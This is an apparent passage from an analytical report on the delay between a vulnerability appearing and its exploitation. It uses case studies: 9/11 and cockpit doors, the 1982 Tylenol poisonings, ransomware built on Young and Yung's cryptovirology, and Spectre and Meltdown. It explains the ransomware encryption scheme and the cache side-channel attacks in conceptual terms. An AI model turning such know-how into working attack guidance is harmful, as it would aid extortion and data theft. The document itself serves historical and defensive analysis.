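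The Commission named imagination as the first of four failures, ahead of policy, capabilities and management. The failure was that nobody took the idea of such an attack any further, so "failure of imagination" is a poor description if it means that nobody thought of it. The Commission acknowledged in the same chapter that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". Clarke had been worrying about aircraft since the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, though he credited this more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings.

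Clarke doubted that a warning about suicide hijackings would have made much difference. He testified that it would have been one more speculative theory, because the government received tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorism. This is a good argument against expecting one more memo to have prevented the attack, but it is weaker against the four-step method, which would have given analysts a way to pick out the reports that mattered. In July 2001 an FBI report described potential terrorists' interest in flight training in Arizona, and in August officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. CIA staff briefed their director on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the news had no effect on warnings. Anyone already looking for terrorists in flight schools would have had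 both the report and the arrest as leads.

But the right warning signs are easier to choose after an attack. In 1999 analysts would have needed similar lists for truck bombs, boats, bombs on planes and many other methods, and each list would have produced false alarms. The Counterterrorist Center had only 30 to 40 analysts, who dealt mostly with collecting intelligence, and the head of its new strategic assessments branch did not start work until 10 September 2001. The Commission conceded that it would have been hard to win support for a costly change to air defences before any such attack had happened.

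Some of the measures on the Commission's list were much cheaper. The FAA could have told crews that a hijacker might want to crash the plane, which would have helped even if nobody had discovered the plot. Flight 93 gives some idea of how much difference that knowledge could make.

### Flight 93

United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark for San Francisco at 8:42 am, more than 25 minutes late. According to *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, American 11 hit the World Trade Center's North Tower at 8:46 and United 175 hit the South Tower at 9:03. At 9:24 the pilots of Flight 93 received a dispatcher's message to beware of cockpit intrusion because two aircraft had hit the World Trade Center. The captain, Jason Dahl, was puzzled and asked for confirmation at 9:26, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28.

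At 9:32 a hijacker told the passengers to remain seated because there was a bomb on board. The hijackers had forced them to the back of the plane, where they began phoning people on the ground. By 9:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Remembering 9/11* (2021), some passengers knew that hijacked planes had struck the World Trade Center. At least five of the calls included this news. One caller said that the passengers had voted on whether to rush the hijackers.

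They began their assault at 9:57. The hijacker at the controls, Ziad Jarrah, rolled the plane from side to side and then pitched it up and down to throw them off balance, but they kept going. At 10:02 another hijacker shouted to him to "pull it down". The plane crashed in a field at Shanksville, Pennsylvania, at 10:03:11 (WESA, 2004), killing everyone on board. It was about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, where Jarrah had meant to hit the Capitol or the White House.

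The passengers on the fourth plane attacked the cockpit 25 minutes after hearing the bomb threat and about 70 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. The Germans at Ypres could surprise an unprepared enemy only once, and the September 11 hijackers lost the advantage of surprise before their fourth plane could reach its target.

News of the earlier crashes was probably decisive in the passenger revolt on Flight 93, but the flights differed in other ways too. On United 175, a passenger told his father at 9:00 that he thought the hijackers intended to fly into a building, and another had just told his mother that passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit. They had worked this out without news from New York, but the plane crashed about three minutes after the 9:00 call. On American 77, which hit the Pentagon at 9:37, at least one passenger learned of the earlier crashes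 by phone, but there is no report of a revolt. The passengers on Flight 93 had the news and enough time to discuss it, and they faced four hijackers, while each of the other planes had five.

### The cost of the locked door

Before 2001, FAA rules required cockpit doors to allow ready access in an emergency. After the attacks, airlines fitted doors that pilots could lock from inside and nobody could force open from the cabin. A strong door had become much more useful because crews no longer assumed that giving in to hijackers would save lives. But the door also protected anyone in the cockpit who wanted to crash the plane.

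On 24 March 2015 Germanwings Flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, gives the sequence of events. The captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Someone pressed the buzzer to request entry at 9:34:31. A minute later someone started knocking on the door and continued for three and a half minutes. The co-pilot did not open it, and the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. The BEA concluded that the security requirements for the door had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash.

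The danger from a pilot was known before airlines installed these doors. In late 1999 EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the sea off Massachusetts, and the 9/11 Commission thought the most plausible explanation was that one of the plane's pilots had seized the controls. The new doors protected against hijackers but made it harder to stop a dangerous pilot. They may still have been worthwhile, since the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, but nobody can count the hijackings they have deterred.

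The BEA did not recommend changing the cockpit door rules after the Germanwings crash. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that the BEA argued no system could prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. The BEA also did not recommend that two people always be in the cockpit, although the European Aviation Safety Agency advised this and many European airlines had adopted it. Instead, it called for help for pilots who might hide an illness for fear of losing their licence.

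## Cyanide in Tylenol capsules, 1982

On 29 September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area took Tylenol painkiller capsules that someone had laced with cyanide, and all seven died. The killer needed no new technology and very little skill, whereas al-Qaeda had to send recruits to flight schools before it could use airliners as weapons. The killer exploited a weakness in the way shops sold medicines that had been visible for decades.

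### Medicine packaging before 1982

American supermarkets and drugstores kept non-prescription medicines on open shelves. People could open a bottle of Tylenol just by popping off the cap, according to WGBH's *Tylenol Bottles Hard to Open for 30 Years* (2012). A stranger could open a bottle in the shop and put it back without leaving a trace, and little except social norms prevented this.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, noted in *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) that the Tylenol packaging had met all the agency's requirements but was not designed to show whether anyone had tampered with it.

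Manufacturers could have sealed their bottles much earlier. Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, dates tamper-resistant packaging to the early 1900s. Companies used it mostly to stop pilfering and to keep shoppers from sampling products or switching caps to get a lower price. Some products, such as milk, liquor and eye medicines, had to have it to guarantee their quality or sterility. So the industry knew that people opened packages in shops, but it saw this as cheating and petty theft.

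Child-resistant packaging protected small children who found medicine at home, and factory tests caught impure ingredients, but neither would have stopped an adult from poisoning medicine in a shop. The murders therefore meet this report's test of a use that differs in kind.

The latency is hard to put into one figure. McNeil, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, began promoting Tylenol to doctors and pharmacists in 1960 and advertising it aggressively to the public around 1975. The murders came 22 years after 1960, but the weakness had existed for longer because it was not specific to Tylenol.

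### The deaths and the recall

HuffPost's *These Unsolved Murders Forever Changed A Common Item In Your Home* gives the chronology of the deaths. The first victim was Mary Kellerman, a 12-year-old with a cold. Adam Janus, a postal worker, died the same afternoon. His brother Stanley and Stanley's wife Theresa came to his house to mourn, took capsules from the same bottle and died too. The other three victims were women who lived or worked elsewhere in the area.

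At first nobody knew where the cyanide had entered the capsules. McNeil's managers reasoned that cyanide in a mixing machine would have been too diluted to do much harm and would have turned up all over the country. Early on 1 October they learned that the sixth victim's capsules came from a plant in Texas, while the earlier ones came from Pennsylvania. Moore (1982), in *The fight to save Tylenol*, reports that the company took this as proof that someone had tampered with the bottles in Chicago, because poisoning capsules at both plants would have been almost impossible.

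On 4 October Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, argued for recalling all Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules, but the FBI and the FDA advised him not to rush. The FBI did not want the killer to think he could make a major corporation give in, and the FDA feared that a recall would cause more anxiety than it relieved. The next day, after an apparent copycat poisoned Tylenol capsules with strychnine in California, the FDA agreed to a recall of every Tylenol capsule on the market. The recall covered 31 million bottles with a retail value of over $100 million.

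### The investigation

Prosecutors have never charged anyone with the murders. The best-known suspect, James Lewis, sent Johnson & Johnson a letter demanding $1 million to stop the killings. He served more than 12 years in prison for attempted extortion and died in 2023, still denying that he was the poisoner.

In September 2026 the sheriff's office in Ada County, Idaho, announced a "possible connection" to Mathew Betkouski, a chemist who had killed himself with cyanide in a Boise church two months after the murders. Investigators had found maps of Chicago among his belongings, along with photographs of him there that they date to December 1981. But the sheriff's office declined to call him a suspect because it had no direct evidence. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Arlington Heights police respond to 'possible connection'*, the Illinois State Police said a task force had examined the theory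 several years earlier and found no evidentiary link. The FBI said that similar claims had repeatedly gone unsubstantiated over 44 years.

### Copycats

In the month after the deaths, the FDA counted more than 270 incidents of product tampering, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence*. Time's examples include pins in Halloween candy on Long Island and mercuric chloride in capsules of Excedrin, another painkiller.

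The number of real attacks must have been lower. The encyclopedia article *Product Tampering* notes that many of the incidents turned out to be fake or staged. People following the news were also more likely to inspect a package and report anything odd.

The reports continued for years. In 1986 the FDA dealt with nearly 1,700 cases of tampering or hoaxes, according to *Product Tampering* (Lance, 1988), an article in the FBI's law enforcement bulletin. Lance calls tampering a copycat crime, as hijacking had been, and says that people who threaten to tamper rarely do.

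Three people died that year. A woman in Westchester County, New York, took Tylenol capsules containing cyanide, and two people in Washington State took poisoned Excedrin. Stella Nickell had poisoned the Excedrin for an insurance payout, killing her husband, Bruce, and a stranger, Sue Snow.

The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Smrt v energy drincích i pomerančích* that the copycats most often hoped to pass off the murder of a relative as a random poisoning. This was much more believable after 1982, because people had heard of a real random poisoner. The Tylenol killer apparently gained nothing from the poisonings, but other murderers could profit by copying the method.

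### Why it had not happened earlier

Everything needed for the poisonings was already available. The shops, bottles and capsules were in place, and Lewis told investigators in 2008 that cyanide had been easy to obtain in the early 1980s.

A lack of motive is part of the explanation. *Product Tampering* describes the Tylenol murders as a new kind of crime, with random victims and no apparent motive. Most murderers want to kill someone in particular, and most thieves want money. Poisoning strangers achieves neither by itself. Adding an extortion demand could bring in money, but the police can trace the demand, as they did with Lewis's.

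The lack of an example to copy probably mattered more. Neither the bottles nor the shops changed between September and October 1982, but the first apparent copycat struck within a week. Evidently, there had been people able and willing to tamper all along. Hoaxes and false alarms make this evidence weaker than the count of 270 suggests, but tampering did kill people in 1986.

Manufacturers did not see the danger either. A few weeks before the murders, at Johnson & Johnson's annual planning review, Burke asked what would happen if something went wrong with a brand like Tylenol. He later recalled that "nobody could come up with anything". The executives were discussing a profitable product and were probably thinking about competitors and sales, but even a direct question about what could go wrong did not lead them to the danger.

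The idea was not completely new. In 1974 Ronald O'Bryan, an optician in Texas, killed his eight-year-old son for life insurance money by putting cyanide in a Halloween sweet that the boy had supposedly collected while trick-or-treating. O'Bryan had already thought of blaming a stranger for poison in a packaged product, but he chose his victim and did not use a shop, so his crime gave shoppers no reason to distrust what they bought. In Idaho News 6's *The Tylenol Murders*, a former coworker of Betkouski's also claims to remember him describing how someone could poison medicine from a pharmacy shelf and return it undetected, though her memory from more than forty years ago is weak evidence.

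There may also have been earlier poisonings that nobody recognized. Three members of the Janus family died after taking capsules from one bottle, which made the cause much easier to find. A doctor might easily have attributed a single death to illness or suicide. As with vehicle rammings, the first known case gives only an upper limit on the latency.

### The response

Cook County, which includes Chicago, issued the first new rule in early October, requiring sealed containers for all non-prescription drugs. The FDA then met with industry experts and published a national rule on 5 November, 37 days after the first death. It required a barrier or indicator that would show consumers visible evidence of tampering, and a label stating what to look for.

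On 11 November Johnson & Johnson presented a new Tylenol package with glued box flaps, a plastic seal around the cap and neck, and a foil seal under the cap, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022), but the company was still selling capsules. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) describes the switch from capsules to caplets, solid tablets that are harder to tamper with than hollow capsules.

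| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 November 1982 | FDA publishes its packaging rule |
| 7 February 1983 | Deadline for manufacturers of capsules, liquids and other vulnerable products |
| 5 May 1983 | Deadline for tablets and suppositories, and for the new labels |
| 1983 | Congress makes tampering with consumer products a federal crime |
| 6 February 1984 | Everything on sale in shops must comply |
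| 1984 | Johnson & Johnson introduces the caplet |
| 1986 | The caplet replaces Tylenol capsules after the Westchester death |
| February 1990 | Packages of hard capsules need two protective features, unless the capsules themselves are sealed |

### What made a quick fix possible

Few companies had to act. Hamm counted 82 manufacturers of the affected drugs, and a single trade association with about 80 members represented 80–90% of the industry. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) reported that the industry backed the rule. Manufacturers had good reason to, since sales of Tylenol products had initially dropped by 80% and a single federal standard saved them from following a different ordinance in every city.

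The change was also cheap. The FDA estimated that the rule would affect about 2 billion packages a year, of which 10–30% already had suitable protection. At one to two cents per package, the cost would be $20–40 million a year. Johnson & Johnson put the cost of its recall at $100 million before tax, enough to pay for the whole industry's seals for at least two and a half years.

Hamm surveyed manufacturers about their actual costs in May 1983. Four companies put the cost of new machinery at an average of 1.85 cents per package, which was more than the FDA had expected. Production lines ran 19% slower on average. The companies that planned to raise prices expected to add an average of 7.5 cents per package, much more than Hamm thought their costs justified. These figures are rough because the survey drew only 14 usable replies, none from small companies, but even 7.5 cents was a small increase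 for a customer.

A single early deadline would have left manufacturers competing for scarce machinery, so the FDA staggered the deadlines, starting with the products that were easiest to poison. It did not need to order another recall, because customers would use up most of the old stock within months. Thirteen of the 14 companies in Hamm's survey expected most of their old packages to be gone from shops by February 1984. Flaws in computer chips are much harder to deal with, because people keep the same hardware for years and manufacturers can't protect it with something as simple as a seal.

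### Whether the measures worked

In its final rule on capsules, *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), the FDA wrote that the 1982 regulation had significantly reduced the risk of tampering. It gave no figures to support this, and it's hard to see where they could have come from. Nobody seems to have counted tamperings before 1982, and the Chicago poisonings stopped before any new packaging reached the shops.

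The later counts are inconclusive. The 1,700 cases in 1986 average about 140 a month, roughly half the number in the first month after the murders. But people were panicking in that first month, and the 1986 figure includes hoaxes, which packaging cannot prevent because a caller can make a threat without touching a bottle.

According to the FDA, every known death from contaminated non-prescription drugs up to 1994 involved two-piece hard gelatin capsules, although tablets were on the same shelves. This is the best evidence that switching to solid tablets removed most of the danger, but it is not conclusive, because copycats may have chosen capsules only because the Tylenol killer had. The FDA considered banning hard capsules but decided against it, partly because a ban might have made people careless about other kinds of medicine.

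The seals did not prevent two deaths in Washington State in February 1991 from counterfeit Sudafed capsules that contained cyanide. The package met the FDA's standards and, as intended, showed obvious signs of tampering: the capsules were larger than real ones and lacked the Sudafed name, someone had cut the foil backing, and the lot numbers did not match. The FDA later replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident" to make clear that a package protects only people who check it.

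The capsules took much longer to fix than the bottles. They were popular because many people find them easier to swallow, and Moore notes that the more expensive Extra-Strength capsules had been very good for the industry's revenues. Johnson & Johnson kept selling them for more than three years after the murders, until another customer died. The FDA first required manufacturers to seal all hard capsules in a 1998 rule, which gave them until November 1999 to comply. By then few unsealed capsules were left on the market.

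## Encryption as a tool of extortion

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money to unlock them. *Cryptovirology* (Adam Young and Moti Yung, 1996) explained how to do this in a way that victims could not undo, but criminals did not use the method on a large scale until about 2013. The main obstacle was probably collecting the ransom without getting caught, a problem James Lewis also faced when he tried to extort money over the Tylenol murders.

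### Two kinds of encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key encryption, which researchers first published in the 1970s, uses two mathematically related keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing.

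For thousands of years, people used encryption to keep secrets from enemies and thieves. *Cryptovirology: The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware* (Young and Yung, 2017) describes how people saw it as purely protective. This made sense as long as owners encrypted their own information. They could lose their files by accidentally losing a key, but being careful with keys does not stop a stranger from encrypting the files with a key of his own.

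### The AIDS disk

In December 1989 thousands of people received a floppy disk in the post with a program that assessed their risk of catching AIDS. After the computer had restarted 90 times, the program scrambled the file names and demanded that victims send a licence fee to a post office box in Panama.

The program used symmetric encryption and contained its own key, so anyone who analyzed its code could find the key and undo the damage without paying. Young and Yung found the same weakness in a later virus, One-Half, which gradually encrypted the hard drive but also contained the key.

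### Young and Yung's paper

Young was a former hacker and Yung a cryptographer, and they began working on the problem at Columbia University in about 1995. They took inspiration from the film *Alien*, in which a creature clings to a man's face and nobody can remove it without killing him. They wanted to know whether a computer virus could be as dangerous to remove. They never settled that question, but they found a way to make a similar threat, a virus whose damage only its author could repair.

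Extortion by virus was difficult because victims can always stop a virus and extract any key it contains. Young and Yung proved that the author of a virus has no advantage over a victim with unlimited computing power, because the victim can repair any damage the author can. But real victims have limited computing power, so the author can gain an advantage by putting only the public key in the virus. Even an expert who reads the whole program then can't unlock the files.

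If every victim needed the same private key, the first one to pay could publish it for the others to use. Young and Yung avoided this by having the virus create a new symmetric key on each computer, encrypt the files with it and then encrypt that key with the public key. A victim who paid would get a key that worked only on his own files. They built a test virus for the Macintosh that was under 7 kilobytes long and finished its attack in 12 seconds. They published a description of the virus but not its code.

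A victim with a recent backup could ignore the attack, and the attacker still needed a way to get paid. In the basic version, the victim was supposed to call a phone number on the screen, which would have helped the police find the attacker. The paper suggested exchanging encrypted messages on a public bulletin board instead, and described a variant in which the attacker demanded a valuable file rather than money. It also noted that victims could lose dollars directly "if electronic money is implemented".

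### From small schemes to CryptoLocker

Criminals seem to have adopted the public-key method by 2006. According to Veeam's *Ransomware history highlights*, a program that year encrypted the My Documents folder using RSA, a public-key system, and told victims to buy goods from an online pharmacy to get the key. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* describes 2007 to 2010 as the golden years of a simpler type of ransomware, which locked victims out of their computers. In 2012 the program Reveton displayed a fake police notice accusing the victim of a crime and demanding a fine.

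CryptoLocker appeared in 2013 and spread by email. SpiderOak's *The History of Ransomware* reports that it gave victims a deadline to pay $400 in Bitcoin, a digital currency people can send to each other without a bank.

| Scheme | Hold over the victim | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS disk, 1989 | Weak, because the program contained the key | Fee sent by post |
| Pharmacy scheme, 2006 | Public-key encryption, by Veeam's account | Purchases from an online shop |
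| Reveton, 2012 | Locked computer and a false accusation | Prepaid cash voucher |
| CryptoLocker, 2013 | Public-key encryption | Bitcoin or prepaid voucher |

### Why it took 17 years

If the attack was impractical without a suitable form of payment, that explains most of the 17-year gap between the paper and CryptoLocker. Bitcoin began operating in January 2009, so for the first 13 years attackers had no such currency to demand. The attack was then practical for about four years before CryptoLocker, and probably less, since few people knew how to buy bitcoins at first.

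The early schemes support this explanation, because each had an awkward way of collecting money. Bitcoin suits extortion because no bank can refuse or reverse the payment. It is more traceable than people often suggest, since every payment appears on a public ledger, which investigators use to add up what ransomware gangs have earned. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) noted that ransomware payments were still mostly in Bitcoin even as stablecoins, digital currencies tied to ordinary money, became more popular. Stablecoin issuers often freeze funds that they learn are linked to crime.

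But Reveton's operators were already collecting money through vouchers in 2012, and CryptoLocker accepted them too, so Bitcoin may not have been essential to the first wave. Vouchers were practical for Reveton's $200 fines but would have been very clumsy for million-dollar ransoms. Bitcoin therefore explains the growth after 2013 better than it explains why that growth began when it did.

A second possible complement was a supply of victims who were permanently online. In 1995 the typical home computer was online only some of the time, through a dial-up modem. This can explain why little happened in the 1990s, but it poorly explains the delay after 2006, when ransomware was already spreading by email. Criminals could also spread ransomware through botnets, networks of infected computers that they control remotely and sometimes rent out. CryptoLocker spread partly through an existing botnet,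 but botnets had already existed for years.

The success of fake antivirus software suggests that a shortage of victims was not what held ransomware back by 2008. These programs frightened people into paying to fix nonexistent problems, and Veeam reports that one distributor claimed to have earned $158,000 in a week. Criminals earning that much had little reason to try something new. They could also take ordinary card payments, because the victims thought they had bought a product. Irreversible payment matters more for ransomware, because its victims know they are victims of a crime and are more likely to ask the bank for their money back.

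Criminals may also not have known about the paper, which appeared at an academic conference. This could explain the first ten years of the delay. But if Veeam is right about the 2006 scheme, somebody had either read the paper or worked out the method independently, which would not have been very hard for a programmer who knew why the AIDS disk had failed. The remaining seven years would then need another explanation.

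Finally, criminals had no successful example to copy until CryptoLocker made money. Young and Yung describe a spiral in which attacks led to news coverage, which attracted more criminals, much as successful hijackings had led to more hijackings. The missing-complement account best explains most of the delay, but several things changed within a few years of each other, so their effects cannot be separated precisely.

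### Growth in payments

CryptoLocker took an estimated $3 million before the authorities shut it down. The FBI estimated that a successor, CryptoWall, had taken more than $18 million by June 2015. Hospitals also became targets. Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center paid $17,000 in bitcoin to recover its data.

The best official figures on payments come from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, which collects reports from banks and other financial firms. FinCEN (2025) counted 4,194 incidents between 2022 and 2024, with payments of more than $2.1 billion, or about $700 million a year. *FinCEN data shows $4.5B in ransomware payments, record spike in 2023* (Paganini, 2025) gives a total of about $2.4 billion for 2013 to 2021, or $270 million a year.

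Chainalysis, a company that traces digital currency payments, estimates worldwide ransomware payments and revises its estimates as it identifies more of the accounts that criminals use. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* gives Chainalysis's first estimate for 2023, and *Ransomware cashouts down 35% as victims snub demand* (Derrick, 2025) gives a later one. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026).

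| Year | Chainalysis, first estimate | Chainalysis, later estimate | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | – | – |

Both sources show payments falling in 2024. FinCEN attributed this to police action against two large groups, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN*. Chainalysis reported a further fall of 8% for 2025, but this is much less certain. Chainalysis has already raised its 2024 estimate by about 10%, and a similar revision to the 2025 figure would turn the fall into a slight rise. It expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million.

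The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 3,611 ransomware complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million. That is about 4% of Chainalysis's worldwide estimate for payments alone. The FBI explains that some victims report no loss, and that its figure excludes cases reported directly to field offices and usually leaves out lost business and repairs.

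Ransom payments are also a poor measure of the harm. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production in several countries, cost £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion). That is about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis found that year.

### Growth in incidents

Most counts of victims come from leak sites, where gangs post the names of organisations they claim to have attacked and threaten to publish stolen files. Chainalysis cites data showing that these claims rose by 50% in 2025. They have continued to rise in 2026. Palmer (2026) reports in *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* that the security company NCC Group counted 1,073 victims in August, up from 973 in July and the most in any month of the year so far.

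Counts of ransomware victims vary by tracker. @IT's *2026年上半期ランサムウェア動向まとめ アサヒを襲ったQilinが首位* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found 2,139 victims in the second quarter of 2026, 33% more than a year earlier. LeMagIT's *Ransomware : léger recul en juin pour conclure un semestre intense* (2026) gives 2,253 for the same quarter.

The trackers' agreement to within 5% is weak evidence that their totals are right, because they all depend on what criminals choose to post. Some gangs repost old victims or copy names from other gangs' sites, and victims who pay quickly may never appear. Google Cloud points out that the claimed attacks also vary in seriousness. FunkSec had the busiest leak site between December 2024 and January 2025, but many of its attacks were apparently minor ones on websites. Attacks have very likely increased, but these counts can't establish exactly how much.

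### Who writes the software and who attacks

Many gangs now offer ransomware as a service. A core group writes the software and runs the infrastructure, while outside partners called affiliates break into the victims' networks. The affiliates may buy passwords or other means of entry from access brokers, who specialise in obtaining them.

The Gentlemen had the second-most victims in Check Point's count for the second quarter of 2026. Leaked chats showed that about nine people ran the core of the group. Its administrator had used AI coding tools to build the control panel in about three days, though Check Point found no evidence that AI had carried out attacks by itself.

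Buying access to a victim is cheap. Chainalysis estimates that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, about 1.7% of total ransom payments, and some of that money came from buyers not involved in ransomware. Another firm, Darkweb IQ, found that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026.

Young and Yung warned in 1996 that if operating systems included strong encryption tools, virus writers would no longer need to understand cryptography. The division of labour has had much the same effect, since an affiliate can rent ransomware without knowing how it works. It has also made the business harder to stop. After police broke up the largest gangs, smaller ones multiplied, and Check Point counted a record 93 active groups in the second quarter of 2026. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that another company, Black Kite, counted 146,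 so the two companies evidently disagree about what counts as a group.

### Whether the paper helped attackers or defenders

Modern ransomware works much as Young and Yung described, but its developers may not have learned the method from them. Combining a fast symmetric key with a public key is a standard way to encrypt large files, and a competent programmer could have thought of using it for extortion. Young and Yung do not claim that any attacker had read their paper. Reading it also would not have been enough to build a working attack. As recently as 2025, the ransomware VolkLocker had an encryption flaw that let some victims recover their files for free.

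The paper gave defenders sound advice, recommending frequent backups, better virus detection and monitoring of which programs used encryption tools, but it had little effect. Young and Yung recall that some listeners said the attack offered nothing more than deleting a hard drive would, and others said that no victim would ever pay. An expert on computer viruses wrote that their 2004 book on the subject was of "little practical use" to people seriously studying malicious software. Young and Yung also found security companies reluctant to describe the attack in detail or discuss countermeasures.

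Young and Yung have an interest in presenting their work as an early warning that was ignored, and their critics were partly right. In 1996 there was no good way to collect a ransom, and a company that spent heavily on defences that year would have waited a long time to benefit. But the advice to keep backups was worth following anyway, because backups also protect against fires and broken disks.

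The critics mistook a temporary obstacle for a permanent one. The paper had identified electronic money as a development that would make extortion easier, so defenders could have watched for it, just as the 9/11 Commission thought analysts should have watched flight schools. They would then have had up to four years to prepare between Bitcoin's launch in 2009 and the appearance of CryptoLocker. Even after criminals had shown that the attack worked, many organisations neglected basic precautions. In May 2017 the ransomware WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries through a flaw that many victims had not patched.

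Backups did help once more organisations used them. According to Check Point, the share of victims who paid fell from 85% in 2019 to about 23%, partly because more of them could restore their own files. Attackers responded by stealing data as well as encrypting it, and some now only steal it. Backups do not protect against a threat to publish stolen files, and paying does not guarantee that every copy is deleted. LeMagIT's *Ransomware : le montant payé moyen augmente, alors que la médiane baisse* (2026) describes an attack in June 2026 after which a payment was supposed to ensure that the data was deleted, but a second criminal group had kept it.

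## Flaws that lay in processors and software for decades

The victims of WannaCry could have protected themselves by installing a patch. No patch exists for a zero-day, a flaw that the people responsible for fixing it do not yet know about, and some zero-days last for decades. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, in a processor design that dates from the mid-1990s. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws up to 27 years old in widely used software. As far as anyone knows, defenders found both sets of flaws first, which gave them a chance to fix them before an attack.

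### Working ahead and leaving traces

A processor is much faster than the memory it reads from. As Kocher, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Spectre Attacks* (2018), it may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value that the program's next step depends on. In speculative execution, the processor saves time by recording a checkpoint, guessing the next step and starting on it. If the guess is wrong, it discards the work and goes back to the checkpoint.

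A side channel is an unintended trace of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that reveals private information. Since the late 1990s, researchers have extracted encryption keys from devices' power use and from the noise they make. A program can also learn from timing whether a processor fetched a piece of data recently, because the processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which takes less time to read.

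Spectre and Meltdown combine the two. When the processor discards a wrong guess, it restores the program's official state but leaves the cache as it is. Suppose that during a wrong guess it reads a secret number, 83, and then fetches item 83 from a list of 256. It discards both steps, but item 83 stays in the cache. An attacker who times a read of every item finds that item 83 arrives fastest, and so learns the secret. Repeating this reveals a whole region of memory, one byte at a time.

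In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor on one kind of request so that it mispredicts the next, and a victim's program briefly processes its own secrets when it should not. Kocher and colleagues did this with JavaScript, which web pages can run, and read data from the browser's memory. In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program tries to read memory that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The processor blocks the request, but on vulnerable chips it has already begun to work with the data. *Meltdown* (2018) reports that this exposed all physical memory on Linux and OS X and a large part of it on Windows.

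Spectre worked on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, which are in billions of devices. Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some ARM designs but apparently none from AMD, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Twenty-two years

Flashpoint quotes Google's statement that Meltdown potentially affected "effectively every processor since 1995" from Intel, with a few exceptions. Google had tested the attack only on generations released since 2011. If the statement is right, about 22 years passed between the first vulnerable chips and the first known working attack, in 2017.

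The first idea of the attack may be as old as the chips. Hackaday (2018) points to a paper from the early 1990s that warned about fetching data into a cache across the privilege boundaries that separate ordinary programs from the kernel. But the warning did not include a method, and most engineers saw no danger. Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed a processor's wrong guesses had no security implications because the processor undoes them. This assumption, like the belief that hijackers wanted to live, was reasonable until someone found a way to exploit it.

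The attack also lacked a reliable way to read a cache through timing. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), the security researcher Anders Fogh traces the foundations of this work to about 2005, and Flush+Reload, a technique used in both attacks, appeared in 2014. The delay was about twelve years from the first date, or about three from the second.

### Several discoveries in one year

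Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Google's Project Zero, found both the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in April 2017 and told Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, according to the Taipei Times (2018). l33tdawg's *How So Many Researchers Found a 20-Year-Old Chip Flaw* (2018) recounts that Moritz Lipp, Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz, three researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria, each wrote code at home on a Sunday in early December to test a similar idea. All three were among the Spectre paper's ten authors, who learned of Google's overlapping work only after reporting their own.

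Fogh compares processor research to mapping unknown territory, where researchers start from the same published map and so tend to reach the same frontier. In 2013 one group showed that when an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor carries out much of the read before blocking it, and that the timing reveals the kernel's layout. Two papers extended this work in 2016, and another showed that branch prediction, the guessing that drives speculative execution, also leaked information. By the end of that year, Fogh writes, other findings surrounded Meltdown, although most researchers did not believe the flaw existed.

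He came close to finding it himself. He worked on processors mostly in his spare time, and connected the problem to speculative execution around the start of 2017. In March he suggested a joint project to Gruss and Schwarz, but all three were sceptical and busy, so they finished other work first. He returned to the problem in July, helped by free evenings after his climbing partner was injured. On 28 July he published a negative result describing a failed attempt to read kernel memory. The idea was sound, and anyone who read the post could see which experiment to try next.

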